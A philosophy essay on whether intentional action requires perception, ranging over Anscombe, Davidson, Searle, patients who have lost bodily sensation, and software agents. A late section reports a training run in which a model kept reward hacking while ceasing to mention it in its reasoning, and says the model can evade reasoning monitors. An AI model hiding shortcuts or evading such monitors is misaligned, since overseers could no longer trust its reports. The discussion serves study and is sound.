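| Individuality | The system produces or sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its own parts, including its membrane | People and equipment keep it running |
| Normativity | What is good or bad for the system follows from what it needs to sustain itself | Sugar feeds it and poisons damage it | Its goals come from outside, and it doesn't risk breaking down if it fails |
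| Interactional asymmetry | The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them by its own norms | It swims towards more sugar | It mostly reacts to prompts, though less so when it runs in a loop with tools |

Whether a system meets the individuality condition does not depend on perception. A robot with excellent cameras also fails it if people charge and repair the robot, while the bacterium meets it without eyes or a brain.

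The normativity condition is less straightforward, because part of the evidence is that ChatGPT does not notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them. That sounds like a lack of information, and it no longer describes coding agents, which test their own work. But better error detection would not satisfy Barandiaran and Almendros, because they find no concern about reaching the goal, and a robot might see that it has dropped a cup without this being bad for the robot.

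Barandiaran and Almendros can argue that a travel agent who books a client's flight has adopted the client's goal for her own reasons, such as doing her job well, so she isn't a counterexample even though the trip matters only to the client. They hold that a person's particular goals belong to a network of interests and plans that depends on preserving an identity. This identity need not be biological, so they can also explain a hunger striker, who acts against her body's needs. They would say that a software agent has no comparable interests behind the goal its user gives it. If that disqualifies it, the reason is the origin of its goals, which more sensors wouldn't change.

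Interactional asymmetry comes closest to requiring perception, since the bacterium couldn't steer towards sugar without sensing it. But Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails this condition because its input drives it too much, not because it lacks input. They compare a prompt to a push that sends the system rolling downhill. They also describe a nurse looking after a hospital patient. The care serves the patient's needs, but he isn't acting, because the nurse is the source of what happens. He may see and feel everything she does, so perceiving an interaction does not make someone its source.

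Two of the three failures are failures to maintain oneself or to set one's own norms, and the third is mainly a lack of initiative, so none of them is a failure of perception. It is also doubtful whether intending requires all three conditions. They fit the bacterium very well, but a bacterium doesn't intend anything, and it is not obvious why a being that makes plans would also have to make its own membrane.

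### Acting without perceiving

Tyler Burge also thinks that very simple organisms act, and he is stricter than most about what counts as perception. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that actions such as eating, mating and navigating evolved before representation, so organisms found food before any of them could represent it as being in a certain place.

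Like the salmon following its chemical traces, such organisms sense things but don't perceive them in Burge's sense. He describes the job of perceptual states as "to get something right, not to get something done". As the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book explains, saying that a plant's light-sensitive cells "represent" the sun would not help explain why the plant turns.

On this view, an agent must receive perceptual input to act, but it need not represent its surroundings. Burge's evidence is mostly that we naturally say a paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims and eats. He considers these things the whole organism does, unlike the passage of proteins through its membrane. That distinction is hard to draw in a creature without a central nervous system, but the example shows that biologists can explain goal-directed movement without assuming that the creature represents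 its surroundings.

Fulda (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about bacteria in *Natural Agency*, arguing that they adapt too well to count as mere automata but lack the open-ended response to reasons that thinking agents have. Noe (2006) partly disagrees with Burge. In *Precis of Action in Perception*, he holds that moving oneself depends on perceptual self-awareness, such as the sense of where one's limbs are. On this view, a bacterium that moves itself must have some primitive form of that awareness. The disagreement may be partly about the word "perception", because Burge can agree that a swimming cell registers something about its own state. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* sets out Susan Hurley's view that a perceiver with no capacity for agency makes no sense. This is the converse claim, that perception requires agency, and even if it is true, there could be agents that don't perceive.

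Burge's simple organisms don't show that intentional action is possible without representation, because he counts intentions as states that are about something, and a paramecium presumably has none. But he doesn't hold that all such states get their content from the thinker's own perception. On his view, some of our concepts depend on other people who connect us to the environment, and beliefs about logic and mathematics depend mostly on getting their subject matter right. His view therefore allows for the thinker that intends to have a letter sent to Maria Rossi, or to prove a theorem.

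### A software agent's surroundings

*Agentic Software* (2026) describes the working of a software agent in two steps. In slightly simplified notation:

aₜ = M(sₜ, m)

sₜ₊₁ = exec(aₜ)

The model M chooses an action aₜ based on the current state sₜ and its memory m. Other software then executes the action, which produces the next state. The result of a calculation depends only on the action, but the result of a booking also depends on what other customers have done. It would therefore be more accurate to write sₜ₊₁ = exec(aₜ, wₜ), where wₜ is the state of the world at that moment, than to make the result depend on the action alone. The error message about the taken seat counts as perception as input because it carries information about wₜ.

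For an agent, reading a file can be more like remembering than perceiving. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model acts only on the text in its limited input window, called its context. The paper compares files that the agent reads at the start of every session to a person's general knowledge, and the records the agent keeps to memories of particular events. An agent that opens its own to-do list learns what it decided earlier, but if it opens a shared calendar and finds that a colleague has moved a meeting, it learns about its surroundings.

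Even a calendar or an airline database can count as an agent's surroundings. The airline's database exists independently of the agent, changes without its help and can make its plans fail, and a booking there puts a person on a plane. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, argues that agents must be able to sense and manipulate the external world they inhabit, and that agency over a limited world, such as a simple game, is itself limited. One example is a program that had learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The program struggled when the paddle was a little higher on the screen, whereas people adapted quickly. This example concerns how much such a system can do, not whether it has surroundings.

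Even a text-only chatbot has surroundings in the sense that what it writes affects what the user types next. Butlin imagines a chatbot that could predict how a user would respond to various replies and choose the reply that would lead to the best conversation. That would be instrumental behaviour, with the user as the environment.

It is harder to say whether the software agent has perceptual representations. When it reads that the seat has gone, it may form a state about the flight that can be wrong if, say, the message is out of date. It may also recognise the same fact in an error code, a web page and an email, which resembles the constancy that Burge looks for. But a woman who reads in a newspaper that it is raining in Rome perceives the newspaper, not the rain, and the software agent gets its information without even seeing a page. The agent represents its surroundings, but in a way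 that is more like accepting a report than seeing. Barandiaran and Almendros note that on the traditional view of the mind as a reasoner, this makes little difference. For example, someone can take an umbrella because of a forecast without having seen any rain.

### Prediction fitted with control

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts software agents with brains. Brains evolved to control bodies, and they predict because prediction improves control. A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers add control afterwards. Software called the runtime writes the model's input, executes its commands, and often decides when to retry or stop. The "Cartesian cut", named after Descartes's division between mind and body, is the boundary between the model and the runtime.

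Everything that passes between the model and the runtime has to take the form of text or some other fixed code. In an animal, signals about the body and about errors in movement are continuously available to the systems that choose what to do. A model receives such information only if the runtime puts it into the model's context. Suppose a booking fails twice, and the runtime automatically tries again, succeeds and reports only the success. The system as a whole has detected and corrected two failures, but the model has no record of them. If guidance is a mark of action, as Frankfurt thought, it matters whether the runtime is part of the agent.

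The division within such a system can weaken as models learn by reinforcement from long tasks and take over decisions about which tool to use, how to recover from an error and when to stop. The model then depends less on rules that engineers wrote, although its information still arrives through the same narrow channel. None of this shows that a divided system can't intend anything. A narrow channel makes an agent clumsy in situations that change quickly, but a task such as booking a flight doesn't involve such rapid change.

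### Where the agent ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. One choice is where to draw the boundary. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a software agent, the boundary determines what counts as input:

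| What the boundary encloses | The agent's own notes | A rule to stop after 50 commands | News that the seat has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Input | Outside the agent | Input |
| The model, the runtime and its stored files | Memory | Part of the agent | Input |
| All of these and the airline's booking system | Memory | Part of the agent | An internal event |

The other choices concern the remaining conditions for agency. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one uses to describe the causes. Whether it has a goal depends on what counts as a meaningful goal, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as aiming at 20 degrees. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself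 has to change.

In their enactive account of ChatGPT, Barandiaran and Almendros say that its own activity doesn't directly affect it, though they admit that it is hard to tell which part of ChatGPT is the system. Their claim is true of the trained network, which stays the same while people use it, but not of the network together with its notes, which the agent rewrites as it works. Even so, this larger system doesn't sustain itself as a bacterium does.

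Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples require. The speed of a passenger walking through a train depends on whether we measure it from the train or from the ground, but once we choose, there is only one right answer, and some choices suit a purpose better than others. They mention Dennett's idea of preferring the most useful description, and by that standard the last boundary in the table is a poor one. The airline's system serves other customers and can reject the agent's requests, and if it were part of the agent, the agent would be buying a ticket from itself. If we draw either of the other boundaries, the news about the seat comes from outside the agent, so an agent that reads it and looks for another flight is responding to its surroundings.

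## Knowing what one is doing

The blindfolded woman with the heavy tray can't perceive the wrench, but if someone asks what she is doing, she can answer at once that she is moving it into the corner. Some philosophers think that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. If they are right, and people can know this only through perception, then intentional action requires perception. Elizabeth Anscombe agreed that the knowledge is necessary but denied that it comes from observation.

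### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. This sense is hard to define. A man who says he knocked a cup off the table because he was startled has answered "Why?", but he hasn't given a reason for acting. The question still applies when someone answers "For no particular reason", so idle doodling can be intentional, but it doesn't apply when the answer is "I didn't know I was doing that".

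Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down. He does this to work a pump, he works the pump to supply a house with water, and he supplies the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people inside. Each of these purposes gives another description of what he is doing intentionally. If he hadn't realised that he was pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally, though he might still have been moving his arm intentionally.

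A woman has to look at a board to find out what someone else is writing on it, but she can know what she herself is writing without looking. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. It extends beyond actions, since people usually know where their limbs are in this way, and a man falling asleep can know that his leg has jerked. Anscombe counted the jerk as involuntary because the man can know what caused it only by observation. Knowledge without observation can still involve signals from the body. Nerves in the muscles and joints carry information about where the limbs are, even when nobody pays attention to it.

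Another of Anscombe's examples depends less on the body. A man directs a project he can't see, and he knows what is going on there because he gives the orders. A software agent sending commands to distant computers is in much the same position. Anscombe herself raised the problem of how the man can know what is being done if nobody carries out his orders.

Part of Anscombe's answer is an example in which a man buys things from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Michael Thompson's encyclopedia entry on Anscombe explains that if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, but the shopper corrects what is in the basket. A software agent can keep both kinds of list, as a plan and a log. If its plan names the nine o'clock flight and it has booked the ten o'clock one, the mistake is in the booking. If its log doesn't match the airline's records,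 the mistake is probably in the log.

This explains why a failed action doesn't show that the plan was a false report, but an agent who fails still lacks knowledge of what he is doing. Ozaltun quotes John McDowell's view that there is knowledge in intention only if what the agent says is happening is happening. So the director's orders must be having their effect for him to know what he is doing, but it doesn't follow that he must perceive the effect.

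Anscombe's test also provides less support for a knowledge requirement than it first seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I didn't realise I was doing that" normally expresses complete unawareness, so a man who only suspected that he was pumping water wouldn't say it. The question can also supply the knowledge it is supposed to test for, because anyone asked "Why are you pumping water?" learns that he is pumping water.

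Some of Anscombe's followers therefore rely on a different argument. Someone who is doing something intentionally can properly assert that she is doing it, and people can properly assert only what they know, so she must know that she is doing it. This argument avoids the problem with the question, but it fails if people can do something intentionally while being able to say only that they think they are doing it.

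### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies at once. The man can't see the lower sheets and isn't at all confident that the pressure is reaching them. Davidson argued that if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he doesn't know that he is.

Defenders of Anscombe reply that someone can be doing something without finishing it, as when a person is crossing a road and a car hits her halfway. If the copier can check the sheets and write the page again, he may know that he is making ten copies without knowing that this attempt will produce them. If he has only one attempt, they say, success would be too accidental to be intentional.

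The reply works for the copier who can try again, but it is less convincing for the one who can't. A basketball player who makes half her free throws doesn't know that the next one will go in, but if it does, few people would say she scored by accident.

John Schwenkler gives a case that avoids the dispute about luck. A man is filling a cistern to poison the people in the house. He knows that several cisterns in the area are broken and that his may be one of them, though it is in fact sound. He is fully in control of his action and has a reason for it, but the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling the cistern. This seems to be a clear case of intentional action without knowledge.

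Davidson kept a weaker requirement, that the agent must know what he is doing under at least one description. The copier, for example, knows that he is writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Kieran Setiya that challenges even this requirement. A man recovering from paralysis tries to clench his fist behind his back while his hand is under anaesthetic. The hand closes, and he seems to have closed it intentionally, but he may not believe that it has moved and knows only that he is trying.

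The copier can find out whether he succeeded by lifting the top sheet and counting the legible copies. Anscombe conceded that knowledge of one's own action often rests partly on observation, and claimed only that it goes beyond what observation can support. People therefore rely heavily on perception to learn what they have achieved. But counting the copies afterwards doesn't make the pressing intentional, since it was either intentional or not before he lifted the sheet.

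People may know what they are doing without checking because they infer it from what they intend and what they know about their own abilities. Paul Grice held this view, and thought that if an intention included a belief formed without prior evidence, making a decision would amount to "licensed wishful thinking". Sarah Paul has developed the view, adding that the inference can be so quick and automatic that it doesn't feel like one.

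On this account, people rely on past perception. A copier who has checked hundreds of stacks of paper has good reason to believe that pressing this hard works, and he can rely on that belief in the dark. But the agent may not need to have done the perceiving itself. A software agent could get the same information from a manual, or training could build the right expectation into it. Setiya argues instead that someone who knows how to do a thing is entitled to believe, without first collecting evidence, that she is doing it. The agent would then need a skill, and perception would matter only to how the agent acquired it.

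### When people lose a sense

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), discussed a patient who had lost the feeling in a limb. The French doctor Octave Landry had the patient close his eyes and try to move the limb, and then held it still. The patient believed he had moved it, and was surprised when he opened his eyes and saw that it had not moved.

The patient knew what he was trying to do and had no trouble forming the intention, but he was wrong about what had happened. In a healthy person, signals from the arm would have corrected the mistake immediately. Without them, his belief seems to have come from his intention, which is close to what Grice feared. The agent that posts a letter to Rome and concludes on Friday that it has arrived could make the same mistake.

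Ian Waterman has lived with a much more extensive loss, which Jonathan Cole, a doctor who worked with him for years, describes in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991). In 1971, when Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of body position from below his neck. He could still feel pain and temperature. The nerves that drive his muscles also survived, so he could move his arms and legs, but at first he couldn't control where they went. He spent well over a year learning to sit, stand and walk again by watching his body and thinking about each movement. If the lights went out while he was standing, he fell.

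Waterman's falls show how much some actions depend on feedback. But they don't show that the feedback must come from one particular sense, because he came to rely mostly on sight instead. His case also fits badly with the idea that a person must know where her limbs are without observation in order to act. Waterman finds out where his limbs are by looking, yet he walks more deliberately than most people. Anscombe could reply that he needs to look to keep his legs doing what he wants, but not to know that he is walking to the door.

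Cole, Gallagher and McNeill (2002), in *Gesture Following Deafferentation*, found that Waterman could still gesture in time with his speech when a screen hid his hands. Practical tasks such as handling objects were much harder for him without sight. This matches the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control in robots. Reaching for a cup requires more accuracy than gesturing, because a small error that leaves a gesture understandable can make the hand miss the cup.

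### Actions inside the head

A mental action, such as picturing a room, needs no movement. Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, used mental actions to look for awareness in 54 patients with severe brain injuries, all diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. Inside a brain scanner, the patients heard requests to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, to imagine walking through familiar streets or around their home. In healthy people, these two tasks activate different parts of the brain.

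Five of the 54 patients produced the right patterns, and four of those five had a diagnosis of vegetative state. Monti and colleagues then asked one of them six yes-or-no questions about his life, with one kind of imagery standing for "yes" and the other for "no". His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of the questions, and there was no usable response to the sixth.

The patient's imagery lasted for periods of about 30 seconds, which is long for an automatic reaction to hearing the word "tennis". His answers to the questions are better evidence that he was deciding what to imagine. The cue to respond was the same word, "answer", whichever reply was correct, so he had to work out the reply and choose the imagery that stood for it. He seems to have been doing one thing as a means to another, although he couldn't move on request or see any result.

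Communication with dreamers is a similar case. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, most of the body's muscles are paralysed but the eyes can still move. People sometimes realise that they are dreaming, which is called lucid dreaming, and can carry out an instruction they received before falling asleep. In *Real-Time Dialogue between Experimenters and Dreamers during REM Sleep*, Konkoly and colleagues (2021) reported work by four laboratories with 36 participants. The researchers asked sleeping people questions and had them reply with signals such as eye movements. One dreamer heard "eight minus six" and answered by moving his eyes from left to right twice.

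| Response to a question during a lucid dream | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29 | 18.4% |
| Wrong | 5 | 3.2% |
| Unclear | 28 | 17.7% |
| None | 96 | 60.8% |

Most attempts failed, but when a dreamer gave a clear answer, it was usually right. Some dreamers later said the question had reached them as part of the dream, for instance through a radio. The dreamers were perceiving almost nothing of the room around them, but they had plenty of experience, since a dream can seem as vivid as waking life.

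These cases show that someone can act intentionally without perceiving a movement of her own or any effect on the world around her. They don't show that a system without any input, past or present, could act intentionally, because all these people had perceived the world for years before the tests. Nobody can imagine playing tennis without having learned what tennis is, and the patients had presumably learned it mostly by watching or playing. The patients and the dreamers also perceived their instructions, which were spoken or, for some of the dreamers, given as flashing lights.

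Hearing the instruction may also matter less for the patients' ability to act intentionally than for the researchers' ability to detect it. A patient who decided on her own to imagine a tennis match would be doing the same thing, but the scan would give nobody a reason to think she meant to.

### Asking a model whether it meant it

Users of a language model can sometimes write the start of its reply for it, and the model then continues as if the words were its own. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this technique, called prefilling, to test whether the company's Claude models refer back to their own earlier states. The test in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, goes like this:

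1. The model gets a sentence and a request to say the first word that comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The model usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident, but it doesn't need any knowledge of its own earlier state to say this. If the sentence was about a painting, anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was an odd reply.

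Lindsey therefore changed the model's state without changing the text. He recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while it was reading the sentence. The model was then more likely to accept "bread" as the word it had meant, and made up a story about why bread had come to mind.

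Lindsey tried this on 50 pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model disowned the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the rate fell markedly when he made the change slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. As a control, he added the pattern for a different word, to rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect. Adding the pattern for the right word only after the reply, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't have a similar effect. So the model was relying at least partly on something from before the reply.

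The scoring was somewhat generous. Sometimes a model said it had meant the word and then backed down because its own explanation sounded bizarre. Lindsey didn't count these answers as disowning the word. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many of the other models showed it to a smaller degree.

Anscombe's distinction fits this test well. The model could judge whether it meant a word by reading the conversation, which would be like a woman looking at the board to see what she has written. Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it depends on the model's internal state by a route that doesn't run through its earlier output. The word test suggests that models have such a route, and that it can mislead them. The altered model accepted as its own a word it hadn't produced, much as Landry's patient believed he had made a movement that never happened.

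But the patient had intended to move, and it's less clear that the model with the added pattern had intended to say "bread". A state can be about bread without being a commitment to say "bread". The model may have detected only that the reply matched something already active in the network. Lindsey calls the earlier state a possible "intention" partly because he took the pattern from a moment when the model was about to talk about the word, which makes the interpretation reasonable but doesn't establish it. The experiment on planned rhymes is better evidence of a state that steers later words, although it didn't test whether the model could report that state.

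Reliability is another weakness. In a related test, Lindsey told the models that he might plant a thought in their activity and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted thought about 20% of the time, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without one. Lindsey writes that the models still usually fail, that the setting is unnatural, and that the mechanisms could be shallow and specialised.

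Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, repeated the planted-thought test with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also found a success rate of about 20%. The rate fell sharply when they changed the form of the question, for instance to multiple choice. Yet the same model could identify the planted pattern's strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that models can detect something about their own activity without general access to the content of that activity.

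*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues) investigates the related ability of a model to detect that someone has inserted or edited its earlier messages. This matters in practice because safety researchers often write part of a model's side of the conversation, and their tests may be misleading if the model can detect it.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also ran a test that resembles the one with the tennis players. He told a model to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums, while copying out a sentence. He then measured how strongly the network's activity matched its pattern for aquariums. The match was stronger when he told the model to think about aquariums than when he told it not to. Promising a reward for thinking about them had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

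When told not to think about a word, most of the models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words, as people do when told not to think of a white bear. In Opus 4.1, this representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence the model wrote. In older models, it was still present at the last layer, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word.

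The pattern was a response to the instruction and not just to the word "aquariums". Lindsey checked this by comparing prompts that merely mentioned the word in a positive or negative way, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between these was much smaller or absent.

This is a kind of control over an internal state, and it need not show in the copied sentence. It is harder to say whether it is a mental action. The patient who imagined tennis to answer "yes" used the imagery for a purpose, and his answers were correct. The model followed the prompt, but thinking about aquariums served no further purpose in Lindsey's test. A closer match would be a model that had to use one thought for "yes" and another for "no" while researchers read the answer from its activity.

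### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A user can easily ask a language model Anscombe's question "Why?" Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the user can often read a reason without asking. But the training that makes a model useful also affects what it writes about its reasons.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this went wrong. Developers try to discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A program might pass its tests because it recognises them, for instance, and not because it works. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, so the model could do better by not mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

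- The use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks grew in line with the features associated with them. Roughly, for every 100 hacks at the start of training, there would be 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would rise from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was becoming more honest while the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

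The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so pressure on the reasoning is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run.

The model may have formed a plan to avoid detection, or training may have made certain words less likely to appear while leaving the shortcuts in place. The percentages fit both explanations, so we can't conclude from them that the model intended to hide anything. Either way, if the text doesn't mention a reason, that isn't good evidence that the reason played no part in what the model did.

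People's stated reasons aren't beyond doubt either. Anscombe imagined that the man at the pump knows the water is poisoned but says he doesn't care and is only doing his job. She asked whether a person can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. Other facts can count against his claim, such as getting no pay for pumping or having made sure beforehand that the family would be at home.

Researchers can likewise compare what a model writes with what it does, as Google did when it looked for signs of hacking in the solutions themselves. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google also avoids training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem is less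 able to omit its real reasons, so its stated reasons are probably most trustworthy on the tasks it finds hardest.

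## Whether an intention must be conscious

A language model can follow a plan and write out its reasons, but nobody knows for certain whether it feels anything. Some philosophers think this question matters more than the model's lack of eyes and ears. They argue that an intention needs a conscious subject, so a system without conscious experience has no intentions, however well it plans.

Consciousness and perception are distinct. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes sensory experience, such as seeing red, from the experiences of thinking hard about a problem and deciding to act. The pure thinkers he describes would have conscious thoughts without sensing anything. An argument that intention requires consciousness therefore supports the necessity thesis only if that consciousness has to be sensory.

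### Searle on acting and consciousness

When a woman raises her arm, she experiences raising it, rather than just noticing that it has gone up. Searle argued that this experience has conditions of satisfaction, as a perception does. Dardis (2011), in *Conscious Intentions*, explains that her perception of a hummingbird is accurate only if a hummingbird is there and causes the perception, while her intention to raise her arm succeeds only if that very intention makes the arm go up. Landry's patient, who thought he had moved a limb that the doctor was holding still, had the experience of acting, but its conditions of satisfaction weren't met because the limb hadn't moved.

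It doesn't follow that every intention is conscious. A driver may change gear in the middle of a conversation without any experience of doing so, and Searle accepted that such an action can still be intentional. His case for consciousness rests on a more general claim, the connection principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

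1. Every state that is about something represents it in a particular way.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, can represent a thing in one way rather than another.
3. So every state that is about something is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle calls the particular way a mental state represents its object the state's "aspectual shape". For example, someone can intend to interview Superman without intending to interview Clark Kent, although they are the same man.

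If the argument is sound, a machine that could never be conscious has no intentions, because an intention has to be about something. But the principle requires only the potential to have conscious thoughts, not experience of the surroundings. The woman with the plan for Rome keeps that potential even in dreamless sleep.

Premise 2 is the controversial one. Fodor and Lepore say in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle's only argument for the principle is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would separate original aboutness from an imitation. Schröder (2010) objects in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle* that potential consciousness doesn't preserve a state's aspect the way actual consciousness does. The sleeping woman illustrates the problem. While she sleeps, her brain makes it true that she would wake with thoughts of Rome.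 If facts about her unconscious brain can settle that, they can apparently settle the aspect of her intention too, so consciousness is not the only thing that can. If they can't settle the aspect, her intention has none until she wakes.

In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) argues that computers also act under aspects. Hauser's printer stands east of the computer, so whenever the computer starts the printer, it also sends electric signals east. But its program is for starting the printer, not for sending signals east. If someone moved the printer to the west side of the desk, the computer would still start it.

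A software agent can make finer distinctions. Suppose a user tells it to write to Maria Rossi but never to contact the winner of last year's chess prize, and the agent doesn't know that Maria won the prize. It will write to her unless it first reads the list of winners and notices the conflict. Its behavior depends on how it represents her, and we can explain this without assuming anything about consciousness.

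Searle would answer that the agent only behaves as if it represented Maria in these ways, and that the aspects come from the people who built and use it. The philosopher Keith Gunderson, whose reply Hauser summarises, accepted that such machines act but denied that they have the mental properties their acts seem to indicate. Hauser's printer example doesn't settle this, because the printer's program depends on a programmer's purposes. But Searle was trying to show that nothing unconscious could have an aspect of its own, and he can't show that by assuming that every apparent example is an imitation.

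### Experience as the source of aboutness

According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, all aboutness begins with conscious experience. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, describes aboutness as first appearing with a certain kind of experience, after which it can pass to things that have no experience. One can turn the theory into an argument about intentions:

1. A real intention gets its aboutness from the agent's own states, not from other people.
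2. All aboutness comes, directly or indirectly, from conscious experience.
3. So an agent that never has any experience has no real intentions.

The philosopher David Pitt recalls that Jerry Fodor called the idea of an essential link between aboutness and consciousness "intellectual suicide". The idea has since gained supporters.

One of their main arguments starts from the fact that wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs still joined to the body. Anything that causes a brain state through the rabbit also causes it through the parts. So a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell whether people were thinking about rabbits or rabbit parts. But people do think about rabbits, and supporters say that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts. They conclude that experience determines which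 of these a thought is about, since the physical facts do not.

This argument applies to brains as much as to computers. If it works, the physical facts about a person don't settle what she is thinking, so they don't settle her experience either. Anyone who believes that the physical facts settle everything about the mind will therefore reject it. The argument also requires thoughts to have very distinctive feels. But when the philosopher Robert Wilson tried thinking twice that George Bush was president, he had images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches the first time and noticed nothing of the kind the second. Someone who intends to go to Rome might likewise picture the Colosseum one day and nothing the next.

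Long-term plans are another difficulty for the theory, because the woman asleep in March has no experience of intending anything. Some strict supporters would say that she is only disposed to have thoughts about Rome, and that this disposition isn't about anything. Others, including Searle, count the disposition as a state with content. Against this second view, Christopher Peacocke argues that someone may regularly have non-sexist thoughts and still behave in sexist ways, which suggests that what he believes depends on more than what he is disposed to think. The same seems true of intentions. If a man often thinks "I'll write to my mother tonight" but never takes a step towards doing it, we start to doubt that he intends to.

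The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory covers all actual states with aboutness, not all possible ones. Even if it is true of every mind that has existed so far, a new kind of system, such as a machine, might have aboutness from another source. A supporter who wants to rule this out needs a stronger theory.

Supporters of the theory disagree about whether the experience it requires must be sensory. Many think that conscious thought has an experiential character of its own, so a being with thoughts but no sensory experience could meet the requirement. Brian Loar and Adam Pautz, however, effectively limit this kind of aboutness to perceptual and other sensory states. On their version, an intention to go to Rome must ultimately draw on sensory experience.

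Even then, the experience doesn't have to be of anything real. Loar supported the theory with the example of a brain in a vat, where a computer gives the brain the same stimulation that a brain in a normal body receives. It seems to the brain that it is lying on a beach with a cold drink, and on Loar's view its beliefs are about things like beaches and drinks even though no beach is there. It could presumably also intend to take another sip. The brain perceives in the thinnest sense, since it gets signals from the computer. Its experience is as vivid as anyone's, but its picture of its surroundings is almost entirely wrong.

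### Thinking of oneself as "I"

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues from the way agents think about themselves:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

The second premise comes from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do A is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". To show that "I" is special, Baker describes J. Johnson, a millionaire who loses his memory and ends up working on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing millionaire J. Johnson and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he doesn't believe that he himself is. After he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's business empire has collapsed, he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. No description of Johnson can replace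 his thought "I am wealthy", because he might not know that the description fits him.

Baker gives two main reasons for the third premise. The first is that no set of rules leads from facts about a person to that person's first-person thoughts. Oedipus knew that Laius had been killed at a crossroads, and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, without concluding that he had killed Laius. The second is that a self-conscious speaker can't refer to the wrong person with "I". A woman who complains of heartburn may be having a heart attack, but she can't have mistaken someone else's heartburn for her own. But Baker says a computer could systematically answer questions about "I" as if it were a different computer.

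None of this requires perception. On Baker's account, a first-person perspective requires a concept of things other than oneself, but not the ability to sense them. It is less clear whether she thinks it requires experience. She deliberately uses "self-consciousness" in a weak sense, to mean having internal states with first-person content, and she sets aside the objection that machines can't think at all. Her formal argument therefore doesn't mention feeling, although she compares the first-person perspective to the ability to feel anxiety, saying that no procedure could produce either.

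Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies by replacing Castañeda's account of intention with Davidson's, which requires only a desire and a belief that cause the action in the right way, not a thought of the form "I shall do A". The belief has to be about the agent's own action, but Berkich argues that an agent can have a belief that is in fact about itself without thinking of itself as "I". The agent needs to represent itself, which requires much less than self-consciousness.

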